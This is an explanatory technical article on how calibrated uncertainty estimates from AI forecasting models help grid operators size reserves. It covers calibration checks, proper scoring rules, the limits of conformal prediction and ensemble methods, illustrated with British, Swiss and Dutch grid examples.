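# Using calibrated uncertainty estimates to balance cost and reliability in AI-controlled power systems

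## Why power systems need estimates of forecast error

A calibrated uncertainty estimate gives probabilities for how wrong a forecast may be, and those probabilities match how often such errors later occur. Grid operators must commit generating plant hours or a day before they know how much electricity customers will use and how hard the wind will blow, so they keep a margin of spare capacity to cover forecast errors. A wider margin makes the supply more reliable but costs more. An estimate of the likely error lets operators choose the margin hour by hour. Machine learning now produces forecasts, generates recommendations for control-room staff and, in Switzerland, activates balancing energy without waiting for a person.

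A system operator keeps supply and demand in balance on a power grid and keeps the grid within its limits. Great Britain's system operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), publishes its forecast errors every month.

### Balancing, from a day ahead to the last second

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. Any mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which in Europe is nominally 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. According to NESO's *What is frequency?*, the grid operator has to keep it within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz and normally aims to keep it within 0.2 Hz. If the frequency falls far enough, protective equipment disconnects generators, which makes it fall further. The last defence is to cut off some customers so that the rest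 stay connected.

The system operator prepares for each moment in stages. In Britain, the day-ahead demand forecast comes out between nine and ten in the morning, and the operator uses it to check whether enough generation will be available the next day. If the margin looks thin, the operator warns the market. NESO issued such a warning, an Electricity Margin Notice, on 8 July 2026 for the following evening. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) attributes it to heatwave demand, low wind, reduced availability of power stations, limited imports and network constraints.

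Some hours before delivery, operators choose which power stations to start. A large thermal unit can need hours to warm up, so one left cold at noon may not be available at six. Closer to delivery, NESO's control room uses the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which generators and other participants name the price at which they would raise or lower their output. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* describes how bids arrive every half-hour and the control room compares them with its demand forecast and takes the most cost-effective. Only automatic equipment can respond within seconds. NESO's *Frequency response services* lists one service that acts in ten seconds and another that acts in one.

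Operators have the widest choice of cheap power plants when they decide early, but forecasts are poorest then. Forecasts improve closer to delivery, but by then only fast-responding resources are still available, and those tend to cost more.

### What reserve covers, and what it costs

Reserve is the generation, storage or flexible demand that an operator keeps ready for unexpected changes in supply or demand. Upward reserve adds supply or reduces demand if the system runs short. Downward reserve does the opposite if there is too much supply, such as when wind generation exceeds the forecast.

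Some reserve covers breakdowns. The British rule is to hold enough to replace the largest single source feeding the system at the time. The supplier EDF gives the example of a failure of Viking Link, the 1,400-megawatt (MW) cable between Britain and Denmark. Reserve replaces the lost power, and the control room then stands that reserve down as early as possible so that it is available for the next loss.

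Forecast errors have no such obvious maximum. NESO reports that the day-ahead demand forecast missed by an average of 813 MW in July 2026, compared with 525 MW for the same month over the previous five years. The largest half-hourly error, on 1 July, was 4.1 gigawatts (GW), nearly three times the capacity of Viking Link. National demand never rose above 31 GW that month. Wind forecasts were more accurate than usual, helped by settled high-pressure weather, with an average error of 3.2% of capacity, but their largest half-hourly error was still 3.9 GW.

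Solar power accounts for much of the demand error. Many solar panels feed local networks, where the national operator cannot see their output, so their generation appears as a fall in demand. The July figures are an imperfect measure of how unpredictable the weather was, because a migration of NESO's IT systems repeatedly disrupted its forecasting tools.

Reserve has to cover the forecast error, whatever the size of the swing in demand, so a large swing does no harm if it was forecast. During that month's football World Cup, British demand fell while matches were on and jumped at half-time and full-time, but NESO found that this had very little influence on forecast performance.

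When a power system needs more reserve than it holds, it has a shortfall. This does not immediately mean a blackout, because the operator can still buy expensive energy at short notice or let the frequency fall, and disconnects customers only as a last resort. The consultant who writes the blog Watt-Logic reports that frequency dropped below 49.8 Hz several times on the evening of 23 June 2026, and suspects an error in the demand forecast. That threshold is the lower edge of NESO's working target, well above the 49.5 Hz limit that it must respect. In July, despite the large forecast errors, NESO recorded no case of frequency deviating from 50 Hz by 0.3 Hz or more for over a minute.

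Holding too much reserve wastes money, though reserve is a small part of Great Britain's balancing costs. For each month from June to November 2026, NESO forecast spending £10–12 million on upward reserve and £1 million on downward reserve, between 3 and 5% of total balancing costs of £241–359 million. Most of the rest pays for working around bottlenecks in the network. Estimates of error also matter there, because they affect how close to its limit a line can safely run.

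Holding reserve on gas-fired stations also harms the environment. A station has to run below full output to provide upward reserve, and its minimum output displaces wind or solar power that could have been used instead. NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* notes that smaller reserves would make the system less reliant on fossil-fuel plants for upward reserve.

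### Two evenings with the same forecast

Suppose an operator expects net demand (demand minus wind and solar output) of 25,000 MW on two evenings. The first follows a settled, clear day. On the second, a weather front is due around the evening peak, and nobody knows whether it will arrive at five or at eight. The point forecast, the single most representative number, is the same for both evenings, but the likely errors around it are more widely spread on the second. The figures in the table are invented and assume that errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecast.

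| | Settled evening | Changeable evening |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast of net demand | 25,000 MW | 25,000 MW |
| Standard deviation of the error | 500 MW | 1,200 MW |
| 90% prediction interval | 24,180–25,820 MW | 23,030–26,970 MW |
| Upward reserve for a shortfall on 1 evening in 100 | 1,160 MW | 2,790 MW |
| Chance of a shortfall with a fixed 2,000 MW | about 1 in 30,000 | about 1 in 20 |

A prediction interval is a range stated to contain the outcome with a given probability, here 90%. A quantile is a value that an uncertain quantity stays below with a stated probability. The reserve figures in the fourth row are 99% quantiles, so on the changeable evening, net demand has a 99% chance of being less than 2,790 MW above the forecast. The choice of 99%, rather than 95% or 99.9%, reflects the operator's risk appetite, which is how often it accepts a shortfall. A forecast cannot supply that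 number, because it depends on what a shortfall would cost and who would bear that cost.

A fixed margin of 2,000 MW is about 840 MW too large for the settled evening and 790 MW too small for the changeable one. If the two sorts of evening are equally common, the fixed margin leaves the system short on about 2.4% of evenings. A margin that follows the spread averages slightly less, 1,980 MW, and leaves the system short on 1% of evenings. An operator willing to accept 2.4% could instead save money by holding, on average, about 320 MW less than the fixed margin.

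This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated spreads match the actual spread of forecast errors. If a model gave the changeable evening a standard deviation of 800 MW when the true one was 1,200 MW, an operator who trusted it would hold 1,860 MW of reserve and meet a shortfall on about six such evenings in a hundred, when they expected only one.

Real forecast errors cluster by day. On the three days in July 2026 that NESO highlights for the largest demand errors, the average error was between 1,324 and 1,601 MW, compared with 813 MW for the whole month. NESO also finds that its new solar models perform well under overcast or clear skies but need further work for changing conditions, the same contrast as between the two evenings in the table.

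Grid operators are moving from static rules to requirements that change with conditions, according to *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a review of papers for a conference of CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers. MISO, which operates the grid across much of the central United States, sets reserves with the help of a machine-learning forecast of uncertainty. British operators adjusted their reserve requirements before Storm Éowyn, and NESO, Britain's system operator, has developed a machine-learning tool that sets reserve levels a day ahead.

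### Where AI enters

Forecasting is the oldest and most settled use. The Korean system operator, for example, has an automated system that predicts demand up to ten days ahead with four methods, including XGBoost, a machine-learning technique that combines many small decision trees. The system first predicts total national consumption and then adjusts for unmetered solar panels, as de Oliveira and colleagues describe. NESO was less advanced. In August 2026 it was still rebuilding its national demand models around machine learning and expected to put them into production in the third quarter of the year.

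AI also recommends actions to people. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, presents a program at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, that looks for ways to relieve overloaded lines by rearranging the connections inside substations. The first version covered nine substations in one part of the network. In the evening, the program takes the next day's forecasts of power flowing in and out, screens the possible arrangements and narrows them to some 20 to 30 plans, which may differ in how heavily they load the lines or how much switching they need. The operator chooses among them, perhaps using information that arrived after the calculation. Because the plans are based on forecasts, forecast errors carry over into them. The TU Delft thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, from October 2025, counts GridOptions among the first AI tools in transmission control rooms and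 describes such tools as still limited to assisting operators.

Swissgrid, the Swiss system operator, went further and gave a program direct control between January and May 2025. Its "Optimizer Autopilot" predicts how much control energy the country is about to need (the energy an operator calls up to correct an imbalance), picks the most economical offers and activates them automatically. Control-room staff hardly used the program when it began as a decision-support tool. They now monitor it and check its results regularly. Swissgrid's own figure for the savings, given in its annual report for 2025, is "tens of millions of francs" (Swissgrid, 2026).

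Most other work stops well short of the Swiss case. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 benchmarking study, found partial deployments of switching tools like TenneT's at 13 transmission operators, all within test environments or limited control-room support. Only a handful of operators had started to bring in machine learning. One working exception is in Japan's Nagano region, where trained models recommend voltage settings. De Oliveira and colleagues cite operational results in which voltages stayed within their target ranges with far fewer equipment operations. In the United States, the Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects in July 2026, several of them on running the grid. Nearly all are first-phase studies of whether an approach works, according to the trade magazine POWER, and in the most concrete of the grid projects a human operator will review every recommendation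 before anyone acts on it.

Power system operators use AI forecasts daily, a few control rooms receive AI recommendations, and AI rarely controls a national balancing process directly. Much of the research on automated controllers that account for their own uncertainty has so far used simulations.

### Uncertainty about the world, and uncertainty about the model

Two days that look identical in the data can turn out differently, because whether the wind drops at six or at eight may depend on details of the atmosphere that no weather station measured. This kind of forecast uncertainty is called aleatoric. More training data will not remove it, though a better weather forecast may reduce it, so the power system needs reserve capacity to cover it.

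A forecast can also be uncertain because the model's training data included few or no hours like the one being forecast. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. Britain's summer of 2026 offers a likely example. NESO's *June 2026 Monthly Balancing Cost Report* (2026) notes a provisional national temperature record for June of 37.7°C. NESO put part of the large demand forecast error of 22 July down to changes in people's behaviour in unusually high temperatures. A model trained on cooler summers has little basis for predicting electricity demand in such heat, but data from several more hot summers would reduce this uncertainty. In practice the two kinds of uncertainty mix, and NESO also attributed the 22 July error to weather forecast errors and IT faults.

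The distinction matters in practice for an automated system. The research organisation RAND warns that an AI system on the grid could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or other emergency that was poorly represented in its training data. NESO lists similar weaknesses for machine learning in network switching, where errors grow on unfamiliar data and a change to the network can disrupt a trained model. Adding reserve helps only up to a point in such cases, because nobody knows how much more would be enough. It may be wiser to hand the decision to an operator or a simpler, trusted controller.

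Operators need some signal that conditions have become unfamiliar, and the model's own confidence estimate is not a safe one. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues observe in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty-Calibrated Deep Learning for Robust Energy System Operation* that deep neural networks are poor at estimating their own uncertainty. A network can give a narrow prediction interval for an hour unlike any in its training data, and an operator who relied on that interval would reduce the reserve when the forecast was least reliable.

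## What makes an uncertainty estimate well calibrated

*Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a model as calibrated if, over many forecasts, events it gives probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p*. A single forecast therefore cannot show whether a model is calibrated. If a model gives a 10% chance that net demand will exceed 26,000 MW and demand then reaches 26,300 MW, the 10% may still have been right. The definition differs slightly for quantiles, intervals and full distributions.

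### Quantiles, intervals and distributions

Let $y_t$ be the net demand in half-hour $t$ and $q_t(\tau)$ the forecast quantile at level $\tau$, for example 0.99. Over $T$ half-hours, the forecasts are calibrated at level $\tau$ if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{y_t \le q_t(\tau)\} \approx \tau .$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the left-hand side is the share of half-hours in which net demand was at or below the forecast quantile.

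A prediction interval has a lower end $l_t$, an upper end $u_t$ and a stated probability $1-\alpha$. Its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it, and a set of intervals is calibrated if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{l_t \le y_t \le u_t\} \approx 1-\alpha .$$

For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and one outcome in ten should fall outside. Which side the misses fall on also matters, because upward and downward reserve cover opposite errors. Intervals can have exactly 90% coverage even if every miss is above the upper end. An operator who treated the upper end as the 95% quantile and held reserve up to that point would face shortfalls twice as often as expected.

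A full distribution gives, for every value $x$, the probability $F_t(x)$ that net demand will be at or below $x$. Statisticians check the whole function with the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the function's value at the actual outcome, $p_t = F_t(y_t)$. On the settled evening described earlier, with a forecast of 25,000 MW and a standard deviation of 500 MW, an outcome of 25,420 MW has a PIT value of 0.80, because the forecast put 80% of the probability at or below that figure. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the PIT values lie below 0.1, half lie below 0.5, and in general

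$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{p_t \le p\} \to p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

### Reliability diagrams and PIT histograms

A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If only 88% of outcomes fall below the 95% quantiles, that point lies below the diagonal, and an operator who sets upward reserve from those quantiles runs short in 12% of half-hours instead of 5%.

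A PIT histogram sorts the PIT values into bins of equal width and is flat when the forecasts are calibrated. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, find that 10 or 20 bins are generally enough. The histogram makes small departures from uniformity easier to see in a large sample, but a cumulative plot of the PIT values, which is a reliability diagram for quantiles, works better for small samples.

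| Shape of the histogram | Where too many outcomes fall | Usual cause | Effect on reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| U shape | Near both ends of the forecast distribution | Distributions too narrow | Too little in both directions |
| Hump | Near the middle | Distributions too wide | Too much in both directions |
| Slope rising to the right | In the upper part | Forecasts too low | Too little upward, too much downward |
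| Slope falling to the right | In the lower part | Forecasts too high | Too much upward, too little downward |

These are only the usual causes. A model that forecasts too low on some days and too high on others can also produce a U shape, even if its distributions have the right width.

Bad forecasts can also produce a flat histogram of PIT values if their faults cancel out. Gneiting and colleagues simulate an example by the meteorologist Hamill, in which a forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student always forecasts too high, another forecasts too low by the same amount, and the third gives distributions that are too wide. Every forecast is wrong, yet the histogram of 10,000 PIT values looks flat and the 90% intervals contain 89.5% of outcomes.

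### Why calibration needs sharpness

Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Among forecasts whose probabilities match what happens, the narrowest are the most useful.

Their simulation shows why calibration is not enough. In each round, the computer draws a number for the state of the atmosphere, then draws an outcome from a distribution centred on that number. An ideal forecaster knows the state and centres the forecast on it. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the state and gives the long-run distribution of outcomes every time. Both have flat PIT histograms, and their 90% intervals contain close to 90% of outcomes (90.0% for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one). But the climatological intervals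 average 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal ones.

Suppose that the settled and changeable evenings invented in the previous section are equally common, and that a model issues the same pooled distribution of errors for both. To run short on 1% of all evenings, a system operator would have to hold about 2,460 MW of reserve every evening, compared with an average of 1,980 MW if the forecasts distinguished the two kinds of evening. The pooled forecast is calibrated, but the operator pays for about a quarter more reserve and still runs short on 2% of changeable evenings. The pooled forecast is also useless for choosing a margin hour by hour, because it never changes.

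### Scores that reward honest probabilities

An operator comparing two forecasting models needs a measure that combines calibration and sharpness. Coverage is not enough, because a forecaster could reach 90% coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth.

For a single quantile, the standard measure is the pinball loss. If the forecast quantile at level $\tau$ is $q$ and the outcome is $y$, the penalty is

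$$L_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

On the changeable evening, the 99% quantile of the forecast error was 2,790 MW. If the actual error is 3,290 MW, it exceeds the quantile by 500 MW and the penalty is 0.99 × 500 = 495 MW. If the error is only 790 MW, the quantile is 2,000 MW too high and the penalty is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 MW. Each megawatt above the quantile therefore adds 99 times as much to the penalty as a megawatt below it.

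This weighting is what makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome will be at or below $q$ with probability $F(q)$ and considers raising the quantile by 1 MW. The penalty rises by $1-\tau$ if the outcome is below $q$ and falls by $\tau$ if it is above. The expected change is

$$(1-\tau)F(q)-\tau\,(1-F(q)) = F(q)-\tau .$$

Raising the reported value $q$ lowers the expected penalty while $F(q)$ is below $\tau$ and increases it once $F(q)$ is above $\tau$. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the value at which $F(q)=\tau$, which is the quantile they believe. On the changeable evening, reporting 2,790 MW gives an average penalty of 32 MW. Reporting 1,860 MW, as the overconfident model described earlier would, gives 50 MW, and reporting an overcautious 4,000 MW gives 40 MW.

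Statisticians call a score with this property proper. For full distributions, a widely used proper score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx .$$

The integral measures the gap between the forecast distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. It equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better. The score has the same units as the forecast quantity, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster scores 0.56 and the climatological one 0.78, although their histograms look alike.

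The same paper applies these tools to wind speed at the Stateline wind farm, on the Oregon-Washington border. It compares 5,136 forecasts, each two hours ahead, from May to November 2003. The persistence method uses the latest wind speed as its forecast and sets its spread from recent errors. The autoregressive method fits a statistical model to past speeds at the site. The regime-switching method adds measurements from two other weather towers and fits a separate model to each type of weather.

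| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 7.51 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 6.55 m/s | 1.12 m/s |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 5.31 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

The autoregressive method has the best 90% coverage, but its 50% intervals contain too many outcomes and its PIT histogram has a hump. The regime-switching intervals are slightly too narrow, which makes the method look sharper than it is. If the errors followed a bell curve, widening these intervals to reach 90% coverage would make them about 5.6 m/s wide, still much narrower than those of the other two methods.

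A long-run average is a useful benchmark even though it makes a poor forecast. Nikoltchovska, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic and Explainable Machine Learning for Tabular Power Grid Data*, predicted four hourly measures of frequency stability in Continental Europe and the Nordic countries. Their baseline forecast for each hour used the historical mean and spread for that hour of the day. Two machine-learning models improved on the baseline's CRPS by 4% to 19%, depending on the measure and region. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the team split the hours randomly into training and test sets, so many test hours were next to hours the models had trained on.

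### Coverage of 90% overall and 60% when it matters

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 half-hours of 90% prediction intervals. Of these half-hours, 800 were calm and 200 were windy.

| | Half-hours | Outcomes inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 800 | 780 | 97.5% |
| Windy | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The intervals have marginal calibration, which means that the stated probability holds on average over all conditions. They lack conditional calibration, which requires it to hold in each kind of condition separately. Windy half-hours are a fifth of the total but contain 80 of the 100 misses. An operator who used these intervals would hold too much reserve in calm weather and far too little in wind, when the errors are largest. (Gneiting and colleagues use "marginal calibration" differently, to mean agreement between the average forecast distribution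 and the long-run distribution of outcomes.)

Fixing this need not widen the intervals on average. If all the intervals started at the same width and the errors followed a bell curve, those for windy weather would have to become nearly twice as wide to reach 90% coverage, while those for calm weather could shrink by about 27%. The average width would fall by around 2%, and the misses would no longer cluster in windy weather.

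The same problem appears wherever people rely on an average guarantee. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) imagines a predictor with a 5% overall error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Vovk notes that both groups could object to calling the error rate 5%.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage in every condition

An operator would ideally like a guarantee for the exact conditions at hand. Let $x$ stand for everything known when the forecast is made, such as the predicted wind speed, the temperature and the time of day, and let $C(x)$ be the prediction interval. Marginal and conditional coverage then require

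$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\big)\ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ for every } x .$$

Conformal prediction sets the width of intervals from a model's past errors. It can guarantee marginal coverage without assuming how the errors are distributed, provided that past and future data are interchangeable. No useful method can do the same for conditional coverage. Vovk proves that any method that did would have to give infinitely long intervals with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for almost any conditions that have no chance of recurring exactly. Measurements such as wind speed and temperature vary continuously, so this result applies to practically every half-hour.

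The proof compares two possible worlds that are identical except at one exact combination of wind speed, temperature and hour, where outcomes in the second world follow a completely different distribution. The historical data almost certainly contain no half-hour with that exact combination, so they look the same in both worlds. A method with guaranteed coverage in every possible world therefore has to allow for both. Since outcomes in the second world could take any value at that combination, the interval has to include the full range of possible values.

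Physical limits on the outcome do not help much. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that, even with such limits, the prediction set must cover on average at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the possible range. For a wind farm with a capacity of 1,000 MW, a guaranteed 90% interval would be at least 900 MW wide on average. This is no better than giving the full range nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise.

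Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, examine whether it is easier to achieve a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage in any group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of cases, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to raise marginal coverage to $1-\alpha\delta$. In the example of 1,000 half-hours, guaranteeing 90% coverage in any group of 200 means raising overall coverage to 98%. That allows only 20 misses, so even if all of them fell in the 200 windy half-hours, coverage there would still be 90%. The intervals become about 40% wider if errors follow a bell curve, and wider still if the guarantee must cover smaller groups. They prove that no method can do essentially better without further assumptions.

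These results concern guarantees that must hold for every possible distribution, so they are less discouraging in practice than they sound. Forecast errors on a real grid are unlikely to change completely between two nearly identical wind speeds. If they vary smoothly, a method can approach conditional coverage as data accumulate. Stronger assumptions allow stronger guarantees, and Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the standard linear model with normally distributed errors gives exact conditional coverage if the model is correct.

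Operators can also choose the groups in advance. Vovk's method computes a separate interval width for each group, such as calm and windy half-hours, and guarantees coverage within each one. Each group needs enough past data, so one for windy winter evenings with heavy cloud may contain too few cases to be useful. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists a more flexible alternative, which requires coverage errors to average zero after weighting by a chosen function of the conditions. If the weight is wind speed, for example, this requirement rules out misses becoming steadily more common as the wind rises.

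### Calibrated parts do not make a calibrated whole

Grid operators hold reserve against the combined error of many wind farms, but forecasters often produce a separate distribution for each farm. Checking each distribution separately does not show whether the farms tend to produce less than forecast at the same time.

Suppose ten farms each have a calibrated forecast whose error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 MW, and the errors of any two farms have a correlation of 0.5. The total error then has a standard deviation of about 740 MW, and a reserve of 1,220 MW covers it 95% of the time. An operator who assumed the farms' errors were independent would hold only 520 MW and run short 24% of the time instead of 5%. Adding up the ten 95% quantiles gives 1,645 MW, which is 35% more than necessary because large shortfalls rarely occur at all ten farms at once.

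*Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in schedules that guard against a "box" of outcomes, formed by combining a separate range for each farm. The box includes the case where every farm has its worst error at once, however unlikely that is. A common remedy is a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one with realistic correlations. Stratigakos and colleagues instead train a neural network to learn the shape of the joint prediction set from the weather and other data, then adjust the set's size based on how often the resulting schedules break operating limits.

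The same difficulty arises across time. If each of a day's 48 half-hours has a calibrated 90% interval and the errors are independent, all 48 outcomes fall inside their intervals on only 0.6% of days. If the errors all rise and fall together, this happens on 90% of days. Checking each half-hour separately cannot distinguish the two cases, but the difference matters to a battery operator, because a battery that can cover a 500 MW error for two hours is of little help if the error lasts for eight. An analyst can check for this by making a PIT histogram of the day's total error.

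### Why the tail matters more than the middle

The amount of reserve needed depends on the tail of the error distribution, and a slight mistake in the middle has little effect on reliability. But the usual calibration checks give most of their weight to the middle. In a PIT histogram with 20 bins, the last bin contains everything above the 95% quantile, so a model can put far too little probability on extreme errors without changing the histogram much.

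Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 500 MW in 95% of half-hours and 1,500 MW in the rest, but a model describes them all with one bell curve with the same overall standard deviation, 592 MW. Its 90% intervals contain 92.5% of outcomes, so the model looks slightly too cautious. Errors should exceed its 99.9% quantile, 1,830 MW, in one half-hour in a thousand, but they do so almost six times as often.

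The British demand errors of July 2026 may follow a similar pattern. The largest that month was 4.1 GW. If the errors had followed a single bell curve with an average size of 813 MW, one that large would occur in about one half-hour in 17,000, or roughly once a year. One month is weak evidence, especially one with IT faults, but an operator would be unwise to derive extreme quantiles from the average error.

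A model can also be less well calibrated near the middle of its predicted distribution than further out. When Nikoltchovska and colleagues predicted the largest frequency deviation in each hour, their intervals were poorly calibrated at low confidence levels but reliable at 80% and above. This is less of a concern because operators would use the higher levels, though an 80% interval is still far too narrow to cover a one-in-a-thousand error.

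An operator judging forecasts for reserve can check the pinball loss at the 99% level as well as the CRPS, which averages over all levels. Calibration at extreme levels is hard to assess because extreme errors are rare. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so errors should exceed a calibrated 99.9% quantile in only 17 or 18 of them, and several of those may come from the same storm.

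## How models produce uncertainty estimates and keep them calibrated

Some forecasting methods take their uncertainty estimates from the weather forecast. Others derive them from past outcomes or from disagreement between several models. None of these estimates is automatically calibrated, so forecasters often correct them by using the model's past errors to set the width of the prediction intervals.

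### Weather ensembles

A weather ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same hours. A weather service makes one by running its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and a forecaster can also combine forecasts from several services. Converting each forecast into wind or solar output gives a spread of possible values. This raw spread is usually too narrow, because the forecasts share the weather model's faults and don't capture local conditions at the site.

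A statistical correction compares past ensembles with what happened. If the ensemble has mean $m_t$ and variance $s_t^2$, a common version replaces it with a bell curve:

$$y_t \sim N\big(a+b\,m_t,\; c+d\,s_t^2\big).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ remove systematic errors in the average, while $c$ and $d$ rescale the spread. If the best value of $d$ is close to zero, the ensemble's spread carries little information about the size of the error. The correction can fail when the weather service upgrades its model, because the coefficients were fitted to the old one.

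Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles*, feed a machine-learning model five weather forecasts, along with their mean and standard deviation for each hour. For Belgian offshore wind farms, this cut the average error of day-ahead power forecasts by 17% compared with using a single weather forecast. The model did almost as well as one that used reanalysis data, a reconstruction of the weather made afterwards partly from measurements.

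### Quantile regression

Quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile directly. The model takes the same inputs as an ordinary forecast, such as wind speed and time of day, but is trained to minimise the pinball loss described earlier. Gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost, are a popular choice. The algorithm adds trees one at a time, fitting each to reduce the remaining loss, and repeats this for every quantile the forecaster wants.

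Quantile regression assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. This suits wind farms, whose output cannot fall below zero or exceed their capacity. But separately trained quantiles can cross, with the 90% quantile above the 95% one, so forecasters have to sort them afterwards. More seriously, quantiles that fit the training data may not be calibrated on new data, especially at extreme levels.

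A quantile regression forest finds past hours that its trees group with the present one and takes quantiles of their outcomes, so it can never predict a value higher than any in its training data. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) compared such a forest with a neural network on British day-ahead electricity prices in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*. The two models' CRPS differed by only 4.4%, which was not statistically significant. When prices rose above £200 per megawatt-hour, however, the forest's 90% intervals contained 71% of outcomes and the network's only 12%. The forest's distributions still contained past price spikes, while the network had learned a smooth upper tail.

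Neither figure is directly comparable with 90%, because selecting hours by their outcome favors hours when the outcome was higher than expected, and even an ideal forecast would miss more than a tenth of those. The gap between the two models is still striking, given how similar their average scores are.

### Neural networks that output a distribution

A neural network can also output the parameters of a distribution, usually the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a bell curve. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for an outcome $y$ is, apart from a constant,

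$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Raising the variance shrinks the second term but increases the first. If squared errors average $v$ in a given type of weather, the loss is lowest at $\sigma^2=v$, so the network learns to predict wide distributions where past errors were large. NGBoost applies the same idea to gradient-boosted trees.

Early in training, a network can reduce this loss by widening its distributions instead of improving a poor estimate of the mean. In *A Mean Variance Estimation Model for Predicting Total Load Shedding*, Georgiou, Paphitis and colleagues avoid this by training only the mean for the first 80 passes through the data, then freezing it and training the variance.

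The assumed shape of the distribution can also be wrong. NGBoost, using a bell curve, produced intervals for Belgian wind farms that included negative output when the wind was barely strong enough to turn the blades. A bell curve suits some other quantities better. Nikoltchovska and colleagues found it well calibrated for the steepest change in grid frequency in each hour.

### Estimating what the model does not know

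Quantile regression and networks that output a probability distribution both estimate the noise in the data. They don't account for possible errors in the fitted model, which helps explain the overconfidence in unfamiliar hours described earlier.

A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight, a number learned in training, with a probability distribution. The forecaster draws many sets of weights, makes a forecast with each and combines the results. Where training data were scarce, the weights remain uncertain and the forecasts differ. *Calibrated uncertainty quantification for prosumer flexibility aggregation* notes, as do several other works, that exact calculation is impossible for networks of practical size, so forecasters use approximations.

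The same 2026 paper describes Monte Carlo dropout as an alternative that requires less computation. Dropout switches off random neurons in a network during training, which helps prevent overfitting. If the forecaster leaves it on after training and runs the network 30 times, for example, the network produces 30 slightly different forecasts. Their spread depends partly on what share of neurons someone chooses to switch off. Georgiou and colleagues warn that both Bayesian networks and dropout rely on prior assumptions, and that poor assumptions can produce misleading confidence levels.

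A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) credits such ensembles with good calibration in practice, at the price of more computing. If network $s$ out of $S$ gives mean $\mu_s$ and variance $\sigma_s^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the combined variance is

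$$\underbrace{\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sigma_s^2}_{\text{noise in the data}}+\underbrace{\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}(\mu_s-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement between networks}}.$$

Suppose five networks forecast a wind farm's output, each with a standard deviation of 60 MW. In a familiar hour, their means are 590, 595, 600, 605 and 610 MW, and the combined standard deviation is 60.4 MW. In an unfamiliar hour, the means are 450, 520, 600, 700 and 730 MW. The average forecast is still 600 MW, but the combined standard deviation doubles to about 121 MW.

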